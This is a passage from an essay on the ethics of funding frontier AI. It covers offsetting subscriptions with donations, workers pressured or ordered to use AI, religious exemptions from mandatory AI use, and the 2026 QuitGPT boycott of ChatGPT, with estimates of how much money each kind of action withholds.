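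Another objection is that offsetting would excuse anything. A rich man might kill a rival and pay to save two strangers. In *Axiology, Morality, Law*, a response to the philosopher Amanda Askell's doubts about offsetting, Alexander tries to avoid this conclusion. He accepts offsets for acts that only make the world somewhat worse, such as a flight whose emissions cost about $70 to clean up, but not for breaking the moral rules that people rely on one another to keep. The distinction is inexact, but it clearly excludes murder. It allows a subscription to be offset, as the flight can be, unless people come to treat paying a frontier AI company as a breach of such a rule.

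### Cancelling and donating as well

The remaining objection, which Ladish raised against himself, is that a donor might do more good by giving to another cause. Barry and Cullity compare three choices. For a chatbot user, these would be subscribing and offsetting, subscribing and giving the same money to a better cause, or not subscribing and donating the savings. They think the second may be hard to justify over the first if the risk is serious, because helping some people doesn't excuse endangering others. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about emissions, even for offsets that protect people from only some of the risks imposed on them.

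Someone who cancels ChatGPT and gives the $240 to GovAI helps more than someone who keeps the subscription and donates the same amount, at least if she can do without the product. Offsetting doesn't explain why a subscriber shouldn't do this. A safety researcher may have a good reason to keep subscribing, since she would lose useful work without it, but most subscribers can say only that they would rather keep it.

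Foerster's idea of moral triage fits them better. A person who knows she won't do everything she ought to can begin with whatever achieves the most for the effort. If cancelling would be a struggle and donating would be easy, she should donate first. Unlike offsetting, this doesn't require her to believe that the donation makes the subscription acceptable. She may still have a duty to cancel and fail to get round to it.

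Dickens was unsure about offsetting too. He wrote that perhaps people should follow a rule against doing bad things even if they make up for them, or perhaps offsetting was silly and they should give to the most effective charity. He also considered that paying Anthropic might be good if it was the least dangerous of the companies, but he expected that speeding it up would be bad, though he wasn't confident. He rejected the excuse that the company would spend some of his money on safety research, because more revenue would speed up AI and wouldn't necessarily increase total spending on that research.

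Dickens decided to keep his Claude subscription. He had given a lot to AI safety the year before, but none of it as an offset, so he planned to give an extra $240 a year. He rounded his model's 87 cents up to a dollar because the estimate wasn't very precise, which gave him the same ratio that Ladish had chosen without calculating. By the hand calculation, $240 is about 55 times what he owes, so it would be enough even if the estimates of valuations and spending were far off, but not if money can't make AI safe.

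## Workers who are told to use AI, 2025 and 2026

Dickens could decide for himself whether to keep paying for Claude. Many people who use AI at work have less choice, because their employer picks the product, pays for it, and may require or reward its use. Whether they share responsibility for the race depends on how much they control and what they would lose by refusing.

### Orders, expectations and hints

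*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told its staff that using AI effectively was "a fundamental expectation" of every employee. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, bought licences for two coding assistants, and its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, gave engineers until the end of the week to set them up. He asked those who hadn't to explain why at a Saturday meeting, and later said that he had fired people who refused to use the tools. ITPro's *Punishing workers for refusing to use AI is a terrible idea* reports this case and calls it extreme, along with that of IgniteTech, a software company that required staff to spend Mondays working only on AI and replaced nearly 80 percent of them within a year.

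Surveys disagree about how common AI requirements are at work. The Global Recruiter's *6 in 10 US Companies Require Employees AI Use* (2025) reports a 2025 survey of 1,295 American business leaders by a website that sells AI-written CVs. In it, 58 percent said their companies required AI use, and a tenth of that group said their companies fired people who refused. But in Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026), only 6 percent of the 2,078 American workers surveyed said they had to use AI. Colleges4us (2026) describes a survey of 1,960 university staff in which 89 percent said they did not have to.

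Part of the gap exists because many companies require AI only in certain jobs, but that can't explain all of it, because 24 percent of the business leaders said their companies required it in every job. Leaders who answer a survey from an AI vendor may be unusually keen on AI, and what they call a requirement may sound to their staff like encouragement. The workers' answers better show how many people feel they have no choice, and in these two surveys the share was at most about 11 percent.

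Softer pressure is much more common. SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026) found that people early in their careers feel it most, with 45 percent reporting pressure to use AI. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) describes a survey in which 63 percent of workers said their employers encouraged or expected AI use, and 52 percent had used AI for a task they thought they could have done faster without it.

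*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that AI adoption in Europe and the United States is closely linked to whether firms actively encourage it. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 32 percent of American employees used AI at least a few times a week in August 2026. In organisations that had adopted AI, employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported it were 1.7 times as likely as others to use it that often. Neither correlation shows that encouragement causes use, because managers may support what their teams already do.

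### A company that demanded twice the output

A study by He and colleagues had better data than a survey. It examined a software company with several hundred engineers, where the chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineering productivity should double within a year. The officer measured productivity in merged pull requests, which are changes to the code that colleagues have accepted. The company bought AI coding tools with no limit on licences or spending. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

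The company reached its target in the tenth month. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To find out how much of this rise was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use the tools with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. The exact figure is doubtful because two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain effects, and because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

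Developers' output barely changed when the company announced its target. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they began to use AI, and then kept rising with use. A wave of adoption followed the announcement, but the company introduced Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, at about the same time, and a popular new tool might have spread without any target. With only one company and one announcement to study, nobody can separate the target's effect on adoption from the tool's.

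Anthropic's gain is clearer. Average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At the April rate, the company would pay $10,272 a year for each developer, about as much as 43 individual subscriptions at $20 a month. An engineer who cancels her own $20 plan on principle but works at such a company may contribute far more to Anthropic's revenue through her job than she withheld.

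Of the 564 developers whom He and colleagues could track for at least three months, 113 never used either of the company's two main AI tools. Not all of them necessarily refused, since some may have left before the tools arrived and others may have used a different AI tool.

### How far pressure excuses

*AI Workslop*, by the philosopher Karl de Fine Licht (2026), is about responsibility for "workslop" rather than for the AI race. Workslop is AI-generated work that looks adequate but lacks the substance a task needs, so a colleague has to repair it. The paper argues that responsibility for it depends on what each person controls. Managers set workloads, deadlines, performance measures and rules about AI, while workers control smaller things, such as how carefully they check a draft before passing it on.

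In de Fine Licht's view, sending a colleague a worthless report may be wrong even if the sender has an excuse. A deadline or an order to use AI may have left her little room to act otherwise, or she may reasonably not have known that the report was bad. He also warns of what the researcher Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", in which blame falls on the person nearest to a failure even though much of the control lay elsewhere.

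The same principle applies to the race, with different results. A worker under orders to use AI can still prevent workslop by checking the AI's output. Checking doesn't reduce her contribution to the race, and if she asks Claude to do it, her employer pays Anthropic more. Her remaining control is mostly over how much she uses the tool. An order to use AI therefore excuses her contribution to the race more than it excuses sending out bad work.

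An employer's order to use AI excuses only the use it requires. Armstrong told his engineers that they didn't have to use the tools every day yet. An engineer who set up an account that week to keep his job had an excuse for doing so, but not for running the assistant all day because he enjoyed it. Whether using the tool less saves money depends on how the employer pays. If it pays a fixed price for each seat, leaving the tool idle saves nothing until the contract comes up for renewal. If it pays by use, which is how Anthropic earns most of its revenue, every task a worker does by hand reduces the bill.

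A worker who hasn't been told to use AI may still fear falling behind. If the estimate of 1.46 is right, a developer without AI produces about two thirds of what she could produce with it, and a manager who counts pull requests will notice. The strength of her excuse depends on how real and how serious the threat is. Losing a job is worse than losing a promotion, and it is worse for someone with a sick child and no savings than for an engineer whom three companies would like to hire.

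A freelance programmer has no boss telling her to use AI, but her clients can put her under similar pressure. Suppose her competitors work 1.46 times as fast with AI and pass the whole gain on to clients, so that prices fall by about 32%. If she refuses to use AI and works the same hours, an income of $60,000 falls by about $19,000. Few people would call that a reasonable cost for withholding $240 from OpenAI. But unlike most employees, she chooses the product and the plan herself, so she could try a cheaper tool or an open model first, and she keeps the profits.

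The manager who buys the AI subscriptions has the weakest excuse. She decides how much to spend, which company to pay, and whether staff may decline, so she is partly responsible for what they contribute on her orders. She has some excuse if her superiors or competitors leave her little choice, which de Fine Licht accepts as a mitigating condition for managers.

That concession causes trouble when applied to the race, because executives at AI companies also say competition leaves them no choice. Even if pressure excuses the engineer at Coinbase, it excuses the executives less, because they have far more control over what their companies build, and most could accept slower growth without hardship. The principle also limits how much critics can blame the purchasing manager for the race. She sets the deadlines that produce workslop, but in the race she controls only a payment, and other people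 decide how to spend it.

Workers who deserve no blame may still have a responsibility to improve things. De Fine Licht, like Iris Marion Young, separates this responsibility from blame for the past. Workers can ask for AI use to be optional or question what the company buys. He adds that they can't fairly be held to this if speaking up would be dangerous. It probably is dangerous at a company that fires people for refusing to use AI.

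### The race between colleagues

Workers can end up racing each other to adopt AI. In a hypothetical team, ten developers each finish 20 pull requests a month, and their manager gives a bonus to the two who finish the most. AI would raise anyone's output by half, so the first developer to adopt it finishes 30 and is sure of a bonus. Once the others follow, each finishes 30 and has the same one in five chance of a bonus as before. The manager now regards 30 as normal, and a developer who gives up AI while the others keep using it comes last.

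The employer gains 50% more code. At the spending rate in He and colleagues' study, Anthropic receives more than $100,000 a year from the ten developers. The developers gain only if the employer shares the proceeds, which many workers don't expect. In a poll described in Common Dreams' *Majority of Workers Say AI Will Make Jobs Harder*, more than half thought AI at work would benefit only or mostly owners and executives. TechRadar's *Almost all workers want their employers to legally have to disclose AI* describes another survey, in which workers said AI had already raised expectations of how much they could do in a day.

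Workers who don't use AI are affected too. At the company that doubled its output, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to read. A developer who writes all her code by hand may still spend her afternoons reviewing code that Claude wrote. Reviewers coped partly by approving more changes without comment, and automated reviewers took over much of the rest.

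The contest is more wasteful where managers reward visible use of AI. Someone who uses AI for a task she could do faster by hand adds to an AI company's revenue and gets less done. If half of all workers have really done this, some of the demand that encourages investors comes from workers trying to impress their managers.

A manager could end the race among workers at any time by measuring something else or making AI optional, whereas only a government has comparable authority over OpenAI and its rivals. This is another reason to hold managers more responsible than the workers who compete under their rules.

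Some people who fear AI use it at work because they don't want to lose influence to colleagues who don't fear it. Forum users made this argument about society at large in 2023. Suppose a fifth of a company's staff are worried about AI, and the company promotes whoever produces the most. The worried staff can expect about a fifth of the promotions if they use AI, and almost none if they abstain. Managers may already favor AI. They were clearly the group most positive about it in the website Glassdoor's analysis of American job reviews, according to *Anställda rädda för AI på jobbet*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS.

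The argument is sound only for people whose promotion would give them a say over AI. A worried accountant who becomes a senior accountant earns more but has no more influence over the race. A worried engineer might come to control the budget for AI tools, but if she buys the same licences her predecessor would have bought, her years of using the tools did nothing for the cause. Anthropic defends its own part in the race in much the same way, and its defence also depends on gaining influence over AI and using it.

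### Workers who refused

Two American workers obtained formal exemptions from using AI in 2026. Erin Maus, a Unitarian Universalist and software engineer at an entertainment technology company in North Carolina, argued that AI's ethical and environmental consequences conflicted with her faith. She prepared her request with her minister and an employment lawyer, according to YourTango's *Software Engineer Gets A Religious Exemption From Using AI At Work*, and her employer let her write code by hand. She says her output hasn't suffered and that she recently finished a coding task in the same time as a colleague who used AI. This is her own account of one task, and it doesn't outweigh the data on hundreds of developers.

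David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky, objected to using AI on humanist grounds. TechRadar's *Humanist wins ‘first of its kind’ religious exemption from using AI* quotes him as saying that handing his thinking to a machine was "undercutting my ability to be a moral actor". The university agreed that he could do his job without AI, but he must still submit material to AI tools when necessary and work with colleagues who use them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Man granted first-of-its-kind religious exemption against mandatory AI use at work*. The exemption protects his own thinking, as he wanted, but may do little to reduce what the university pays AI companies.

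Both relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which requires employers to accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless this would cause undue hardship. Federal courts have treated humanism as a religion for this purpose. HR Dive reports that employers have found it harder to prove undue hardship since a 2023 Supreme Court decision, and that an exemption is simple if the job doesn't really need AI. It adds that an employer who has let others avoid AI for non-religious reasons will find it harder to refuse a believer.

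When National Law Review's *When Use of Artificial Intelligence Conflicts With Employees’ Sincerely Held Religious Beliefs* discussed the two cases, no court had ruled on a worker's request for a religious exemption from using AI, and one employer's decision doesn't bind another. The nearest precedent is a case against a coal company that denied a worker's religious objection to a hand scanner. A jury awarded more than half a million dollars in that case in 2015, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern*.

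The law is less helpful to a worker who objects to the AI race. Maus and Durman spoke of the environment, jobs, creativity and moral character. A worker who refuses because she thinks AI companies may cause a catastrophe is partly making a forecast, which an employer may call a secular opinion. She has a stronger case if her objection is part of a wider moral outlook that she holds the way others hold a religion. When a request mixes religious and secular reasons, Law360's *Handling Religious Objections to AI Use* advises cautious employers to treat it as religious. An atheist and a Quaker with the same fear of AI may still get different answers, which is hard to justify morally.

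Others refuse quietly. In an Omni Calculator (2026) survey of 918 employed Americans, 26 percent admitted avoiding or refusing AI without telling their manager or team. Their most common reason was pride in their own work, and the leaders who pushed AI hardest were among the most likely to avoid it in secret. Quiet refusal is safer than asking for an exemption, and it lowers the employer's bill if the employer pays by use. But nobody learns that the worker objects to the race, and a manager who notices the refusal may conclude that the worker needs training.

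At Coinbase, open refusal without legal protection has led to dismissal. One dismissal that did reach the courts involved AI monitoring software. Glennis Von Sander-Timinski lost her job at a healthcare services company in September 2026 after refusing to let the software photograph her through her webcam every three minutes, and she has sued, according to Cybernews' *She lost her job for refusing to be monitored by AI*. Her claim rests on a medical condition, so a victory would do little to help people who object to using a chatbot.

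### One employee, a union and a purchasing department

Unions have won more than individuals have. After a strike of almost five months in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that forbids film and television companies from requiring writers to use AI. Other unions have bargained over AI that manages or watches workers, the subject of *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), a survey of union members. Those clauses protect workers from AI that employers use on them, but don't exempt workers from using AI themselves.

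A union can make it safe to refuse to use AI, which matters more to most workers than the money withheld. It also removes the fear of being the only one to refuse. But unions exist to protect their members' pay and jobs, and might well trade the right to refuse AI for a higher wage. American labour law also generally protects workers who strike together, but not those who stay at work and refuse some of their tasks.

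The sums at stake can be compared for a company with 300 developers who each use $856 of Claude Code a month:

| Who acts | Money withheld from Anthropic in a year |
|---|---|
| One developer stops using it | about $10,000 |
| A union wins the right to refuse, and a fifth of developers use it | about $620,000 |
| The purchasing department caps spending at half | about $1.5 million |
| The purchasing department cancels | about $3.1 million |

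Even cancelling would cost Anthropic less than 0.01% of its revenue. Only buyers as large as its five biggest customers could make the company notice, and some of those may sell products built on Claude and would find it hard to stop using it.

Purchasing departments also have more power over which AI company gets the money than over the race. The company that He and colleagues studied dropped Cursor, its first coding assistant, in February 2026, and anyone still using it had to stop. But its developers already relied mostly on Claude Code, so the company was still paying for frontier AI. A buyer who wanted to slow the race would have to spend less on frontier AI overall, and would worry about competitors that didn't cut back.

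A purchasing manager also spends her employer's money, so she can't use it simply to follow her conscience. But she may have a business reason to limit spending on AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code per developer rose twentyfold while pull requests per developer rose by about 70 percent, so each pull request cost more than ten times as much in AI fees. A manager with figures like these could propose a spending cap without mentioning the AI race.

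## The QuitGPT boycott, January to August 2026

People who pay for their own chatbot can stop without an employer's permission. In early 2026 an American campaign called QuitGPT urged them to leave ChatGPT, and by May its organisers claimed 4.5 million supporters. The campaign also encouraged people to choose between AI companies on moral grounds. It gives some idea of how much pressure users can put on an AI company. It can't show how many users feel responsible for the AI race, because its organisers objected mainly to OpenAI's politics and said little about the race.

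### A donation and a hiring tool

Dozens of left-leaning Americans in their teens and twenties started QuitGPT in late January, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. They had learned that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. Together, the gifts made up almost a quarter of what the fund raised in the second half of 2025. Brockman told *Wired* that he gave to support the AI industry and was on "Team Humanity", according to MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*.

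The organisers' other main complaint was that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) screened job applicants' résumés with a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. ICE agents had killed two people in Minneapolis in January. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* suggests that ChatGPT's connection to the agency may be tenuous.

A subscriber's connection to the donations is weak too. The Brockmans gave their own money, so her $20 a month helped them only by making OpenAI, and presumably their stake in it, more valuable. Lepora and Goodin would give this contribution little weight, because it led to the donations only through the Brockmans' own decision to give. But a boycott might still put pressure on the Brockmans, however little each subscriber had contributed.

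In early February, the campaign's website gave many more reasons to leave. QuitGPT accused OpenAI of triggering psychosis, making lonely people dependent on chatbots, preparing to show advertisements, harming the environment and abandoning its founding mission to benefit humanity. The list did not mention human extinction or competition between AI companies. The closest item was a complaint that employees had quit over their leaders' "lies, deception and recklessness".

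One of the political complaints is relevant to the AI race. The organisers called OpenAI the top spender behind a fund of more than $125 million that attacks politicians who want to regulate AI. If a boycott ended that spending, legislators might find it easier to limit what AI companies do. The organisers promised to call off the boycott if OpenAI's executives stopped giving to Trump, the Republicans and this fund. OpenAI could have agreed to these conditions without delaying its next model.

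Many of the people who left also had ordinary complaints. Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, was already annoyed by ChatGPT's poor code and rambling answers when he heard about the donations, which he called the last straw. When he cancelled, OpenAI asked what it could have done to keep him, and he answered, "Don't support the fascist regime." He might have cancelled eventually without the campaign, so even an exact count of cancellations would overstate how many the campaign caused.

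### The Pentagon agreement

The campaign grew much faster after a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. The department wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's models, but the company refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience" agree (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). Anthropic risked losing a $200 million contract.

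The talks collapsed on 27 February. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to put its own models on the military's classified network. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously kept for foreign adversaries. QuitGPT's organisers accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of agreeing to "any lawful purpose", including killer robots, for profit. Altman said the contract contained technical safeguards against abuse, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026).

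On 3 March about three dozen people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that protesters were worried about surveillance, data centres, lost jobs and the power of billionaires. David Krueger, a computer science professor, told the crowd that AI "will kill everybody". He wanted a broad coalition against AI, but Platformer's reporter doubted that the protesters had enough in common. Most of them used AI regularly, and several had always preferred Claude. The protesters also told OpenAI's staff, who contribute far more to the race than subscribers do, to quit.

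In the spring the campaign spread to schools and universities, as its organisers described in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose wrongdoing. Pupils from a conservative town in Minnesota were setting up QuitGPT clubs in high schools, and students at Berkeley planned a QuitGPT rave. At the University of Edinburgh, one supporter had collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth more than a million dollars a year. About 4,200 people would have to cancel $20-a-month subscriptions to withhold a million dollars a year.

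The organisers now also demanded that OpenAI prohibit the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They insisted that they were not against AI. By June, Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, was describing QuitGPT as a youth-led movement gaining attention as OpenAI considered going public. In late August, Engadget published Božović's *How to cancel your ChatGPT subscription (and why you might want to)*, which suggests that some users were still interested in leaving.

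### What the organisers counted

The organisers' totals grew quickly, but they counted different things:

| When | Number claimed | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 February | 17,000 | People who signed up on the website and said they had cancelled or would |
| Later in February | 700,000 | Described as pledges to cancel |
| 2 March | 1.5 million | Cancellations, sign-ups and posts on social media |
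| First week of March | 2.5 million | Cancellations, pledges to stop using ChatGPT and posts on social media |
| May | 4.5 million | People who joined through social media or a petition |

Nobody has independently verified any of these numbers. Dagens describes the 700,000 as users who had pledged to cancel. But by 17 February, QuitGPT was counting everyone who had "taken action", including people who had only shared something about the boycott. This broader count probably explains much of the jump from 17,000, because one of the campaign's Instagram posts had received 1.3 million likes.

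Reports of how many people cancelled also conflict. In March, MediaPost reported, citing the campaign's website, that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions. Farrant had reported the same number a few days earlier as the total for every kind of action, so MediaPost may have misread it. In a May interview, the organisers estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations, but the interview's introduction says they got more than four million people to cancel.

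If the 200,000 figure is right and each person stays away for a year, OpenAI loses $48 million in revenue, at $240 each, and about $19 million in new capital, by the earlier estimate of how much capital a subscription attracts. The total of $67 million is less than 0.1% of what OpenAI was on course to spend in 2026.

The organisers also said that these cancellations had taken $1.5 billion off OpenAI's market capitalisation. OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, so there was no market price to fall, and the figure does not show what investors did. The $1.5 billion is about 31 times the lost revenue, which suggests that the organisers multiplied that revenue by a ratio of valuation to sales.

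### What outsiders measured

Firms that track phone apps saw a strong reaction to the Pentagon agreement. On Saturday 28 February, American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent from the day before, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. Qazinform's *ChatGPT uninstalls jump nearly 300% after OpenAI military deal* adds that American downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13 percent that day, while downloads of Claude rose by 51 percent. Another firm, Appfigures, estimated that Claude had more daily American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. A third, Similarweb, found that Claude's downloads that week were about 20 times their January level, but warned that the controversy may not have been the only cause.

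Sensor Tower's figure for the Saturday is a percentage rise, which doesn't show how many Americans removed the app. The Saturday total could have been about 20,000 or about 200,000, depending on whether 5,000 or 50,000 people removed it on the Friday. Removing the app doesn't cancel a subscription, so some of these people may have gone on paying. No independent count of cancelled subscriptions seems to exist. The organisers claim that removals rose by almost 600 percent, which is twice Sensor Tower's figure for that Saturday.

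ChatGPT's market share, measured by mobile app use in the United States, fell from 69 to 45 percent between January 2025 and January 2026. Supporters of the boycott often cite this fall, but it came before the boycott, as Alberto shows in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT*. Over the same period, Google's Gemini gained about 10 points, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gained almost 14. QuitGPT's organisers consider Grok the worst choice of all, so political views like theirs can't explain the shift to Grok.

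ChatGPT lost more market share in the following months. By another measure from Sensor Tower, its share of the AI assistant market fell from above 50 percent at the start of 2026 to 46.4 percent on 31 May, according to Pearl (2026), in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*. The boycott may have contributed, but the decline had begun before it, and Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, notes that consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini.

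ChatGPT kept gaining users even as its market share fell, because the whole market was growing. It had more than 900 million weekly users in early March. In June, Sensor Tower counted a billion monthly users of the app, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). By September, OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, having gained about 1.6 million a day since March. At that rate, even if all 4.5 million of the campaign's supporters had left, new users would have replaced them in about three days. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott, though, and people who leave for political reasons may be more likely than others to have been paying customers.

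Alberto also considers whether the campaign could reach a tipping point. In an experiment that Damon Centola and colleagues published in 2018, groups of 20 people agreed on a convention, and a minority then tried to change it. The minority failed when it was smaller than a quarter of the group, but at a quarter everyone switched. A quarter of ChatGPT's users would have been 225 million people, about 90 times as many as QuitGPT then claimed. As Alberto says, the threshold for leaving a product may be lower. There may also be no threshold, because members of Centola's groups gained by agreeing with one another, whereas a chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends use a different one.

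### What OpenAI changed

Within days of the Pentagon agreement, Altman admitted, "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He promised to amend the agreement. The new terms forbid deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys. They also bar the Pentagon's intelligence agencies from using OpenAI's services unless the two sides modify the contract again, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's Pentagon AI deal triggers 295% surge in ChatGPT uninstalls*.

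This was a partial concession. It did not protect foreigners from surveillance by the American military, and the restriction on intelligence agencies can be renegotiated. None of the reported changes concerned autonomous weapons. In May the organisers were still demanding an end to the political donations.

The boycott probably deserves some of the credit, but it's hard to say how much. QuitGPT had attacked OpenAI over the donations for a month without getting a public reply. The company gave way only after the Pentagon agreement, when the press was also criticising it and employees may have been objecting. Amodei wrote in a leaked memo that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because it "cared about placating employees". He was a rival in a quarrel and later apologised for the memo's tone, but QuitGPT's organisers themselves gave part of the credit to pressure from inside the company.

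OpenAI also changed course too soon for cancellations to have shown up in its quarterly revenue, but its executives could already see one-star reviews, angry posts and headlines about people leaving. That fits King's finding that boycotts work mainly by affecting a company's reputation. So the people who publicised their cancellations, or got journalists to write about them, may have mattered more than those who quietly stopped paying.

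### Bregman's argument for a narrow and easy boycott

The campaign's best-known advocate was the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman. In a March essay for the *Guardian*, reprinted in the *Irish Examiner* as *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, he claimed that more than a million people had already joined and argued that the most effective boycotts are narrow and easy. A narrow boycott has a single target, as when Black residents of Montgomery stayed off one city's buses rather than trying to end segregation everywhere at once. An easy boycott asks for little because people can buy something else, as Bud Light's drinkers could. He thought calls to leave Facebook or Amazon failed because people would have lost their photographs and friends or a shop they relied on.

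Bregman thought ChatGPT met both conditions. He wrote that cancelling takes ten seconds and that the alternatives are as good or better. OpenAI was also vulnerable, because it was losing money quickly and investors were watching its subscriber numbers.

Scott Galloway, a marketing professor, had tried a broader approach in February with a campaign called Resist and Unsubscribe. It asked people to drop services from nine companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and also listed firms that work with ICE. Galloway reasoned that even a small number of cancellations would slow the subscription growth that supports technology companies' share prices, and that their chief executives would then stand up to Trump. The campaign made an exception for Instagram because it needed the platform to spread its message.

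MediaPost reported that Lucy Atkinson, who studies advertising at the University of Texas, doubted that people could give up so much. According to QuitGPT's organisers, Galloway later concentrated on ChatGPT. His campaign's website now recommends QuitGPT to anyone who wants to do just one thing. This somewhat supports Bregman, at least about what people are willing to join.

Bregman's historical evidence is weaker. The Montgomery boycott was narrow but very hard, since people walked or shared cars for 381 days, and a court ruling ended segregation on the buses. Bregman also chose his examples from boycotts that people remember. Many unsuccessful boycotts must have had a single target and an easy substitute too, as the Spotify boycott did.

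Leaving ChatGPT is also harder for some people than Bregman allows. TechRadar calls leaving a real inconvenience for people who have built ChatGPT into their work. MediaPost's columnist, who cancelled anyway, thought most consumers didn't understand AI well enough or know where else to go. The organisers agreed that many users had never heard of the alternatives. Telling users about them helps the campaign, but it also gives Anthropic and Google free advertising.

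Bregman uses AI every day and wanted to punish one company for its politics, so he didn't mind that people who switch still pay for AI. Critics of the race need people to give up frontier AI altogether, or at least spend less on it. That is neither narrow nor easy, so his argument is a reason to expect them to fail.

One user of the Effective Altruism Forum was nearly persuaded by Bregman. The user suggested that a boycott might be worth some effort, and perhaps some money, if it had even a 5 percent chance of harming OpenAI or making it reform. The user thought the foundation Open Philanthropy probably couldn't contribute because it had a conflict of interest over Anthropic.

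But reforming OpenAI might make the race less dangerous, while harming it might only send its customers to its competitors. A donor who fears the race would therefore want to know how much of the 5 percent is the chance of reform, and whether the reform would be about safety. In 2023 a commenter on the same forum doubted that a boycott movement would know what to ask for. QuitGPT did know, but it asked for changes to donations and military contracts.

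Another objection on the forum was that Anthropic worked for the military too. One participant pointed out that it had agreed in December to let the government use its models for missile and cyber defence. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's larger demand a few days later, someone in the discussion said they thought much better of the company.

### Whether to pay the more careful company

Switching to Claude might do good by rewarding restraint. If a company refuses a government's demand, loses a contract and gains no customers, other companies will learn that refusing is expensive. Anthropic risked $200 million, about what 830,000 people paying $20 a month would bring in over a year. Alberto reports that Anthropic's paid subscriptions more than doubled between the start of the year and early March, though not all of that growth came from the boycott.

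Moving a subscription also shifts resources from one company to another. Someone who considers Anthropic more careful than OpenAI may want it to have more influence over how AI develops. But her money still pays for frontier AI, and the earlier estimates suggest that switching may increase the total funding for it. In late 2026, each dollar of annual revenue went with about 40 cents of new capital at OpenAI and about $1.20 at Anthropic. If those ratios held for one more subscriber, moving $240 would leave OpenAI with $336 less and Anthropic with $528 more, a combined increase of $192.

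Let *o* be the harm that an extra dollar does at OpenAI, and *a* the harm that it does at Anthropic. Switching then reduces the total harm only if

528 × *a* < 336 × *o*

Switching from OpenAI to Anthropic reduces harm only if an extra dollar does less than about 64 percent as much harm at Anthropic as at OpenAI. Giving up both products avoids the harm that $336 would do at OpenAI and adds none at Anthropic. Switching is better than that only if *a* is below zero, which means that money for Anthropic makes the world safer on balance. This is much harder to believe than the claim that Anthropic is somewhat safer than OpenAI. A critic of the race who could comfortably live without a chatbot needs the stronger claim to justify paying for Claude, unless the benefit to her outweighs the harm.

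The ratios are rough and probably overstate what one more subscriber adds at Anthropic, which had hardly begun to spend its new capital. If new subscribers brought no extra capital to either company, switching would reduce harm whenever *a* was smaller than *o*. Quitting would still reduce harm more than switching unless *a* was negative.

The best choice also depends on which wrong a user wants to avoid. Someone who objects to Brockman's donations has a good reason to switch to Claude, because Anthropic's executives didn't make them, but someone who objects to data centres has little reason to, since Claude needs them too. QuitGPT's website also recommended open-source and more private chatbots such as Confer, which may be better for people who object to the large companies in general.

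### Anthropic's record in 2026

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand is good evidence that it will sometimes accept a serious loss on principle. But it refused less than many of its new customers may have thought. According to Platformer, the American military already relied on Claude to analyse data for strikes in Iran, and Anthropic had taken part in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms. Amodei said he objected to fully autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough to operate them. Within a week of the refusal, he was reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon again.

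The refusal was also about how customers may use a finished model. It is little evidence of whether Anthropic will slow down when a more powerful model looks dangerous, which is what matters for the race. A few days earlier, on 24 February, a new version of the company's safety policy had taken effect, dropping a commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

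If a pause by Anthropic alone would only have let less careful companies take the lead, the old promise might have made the world more dangerous, and it's better to withdraw a promise than to break it. But a customer who pays Anthropic for its restraint is relying on it to hold back even when that is expensive. The new policy removed her clearest assurance that it would, just as competition was intensifying.

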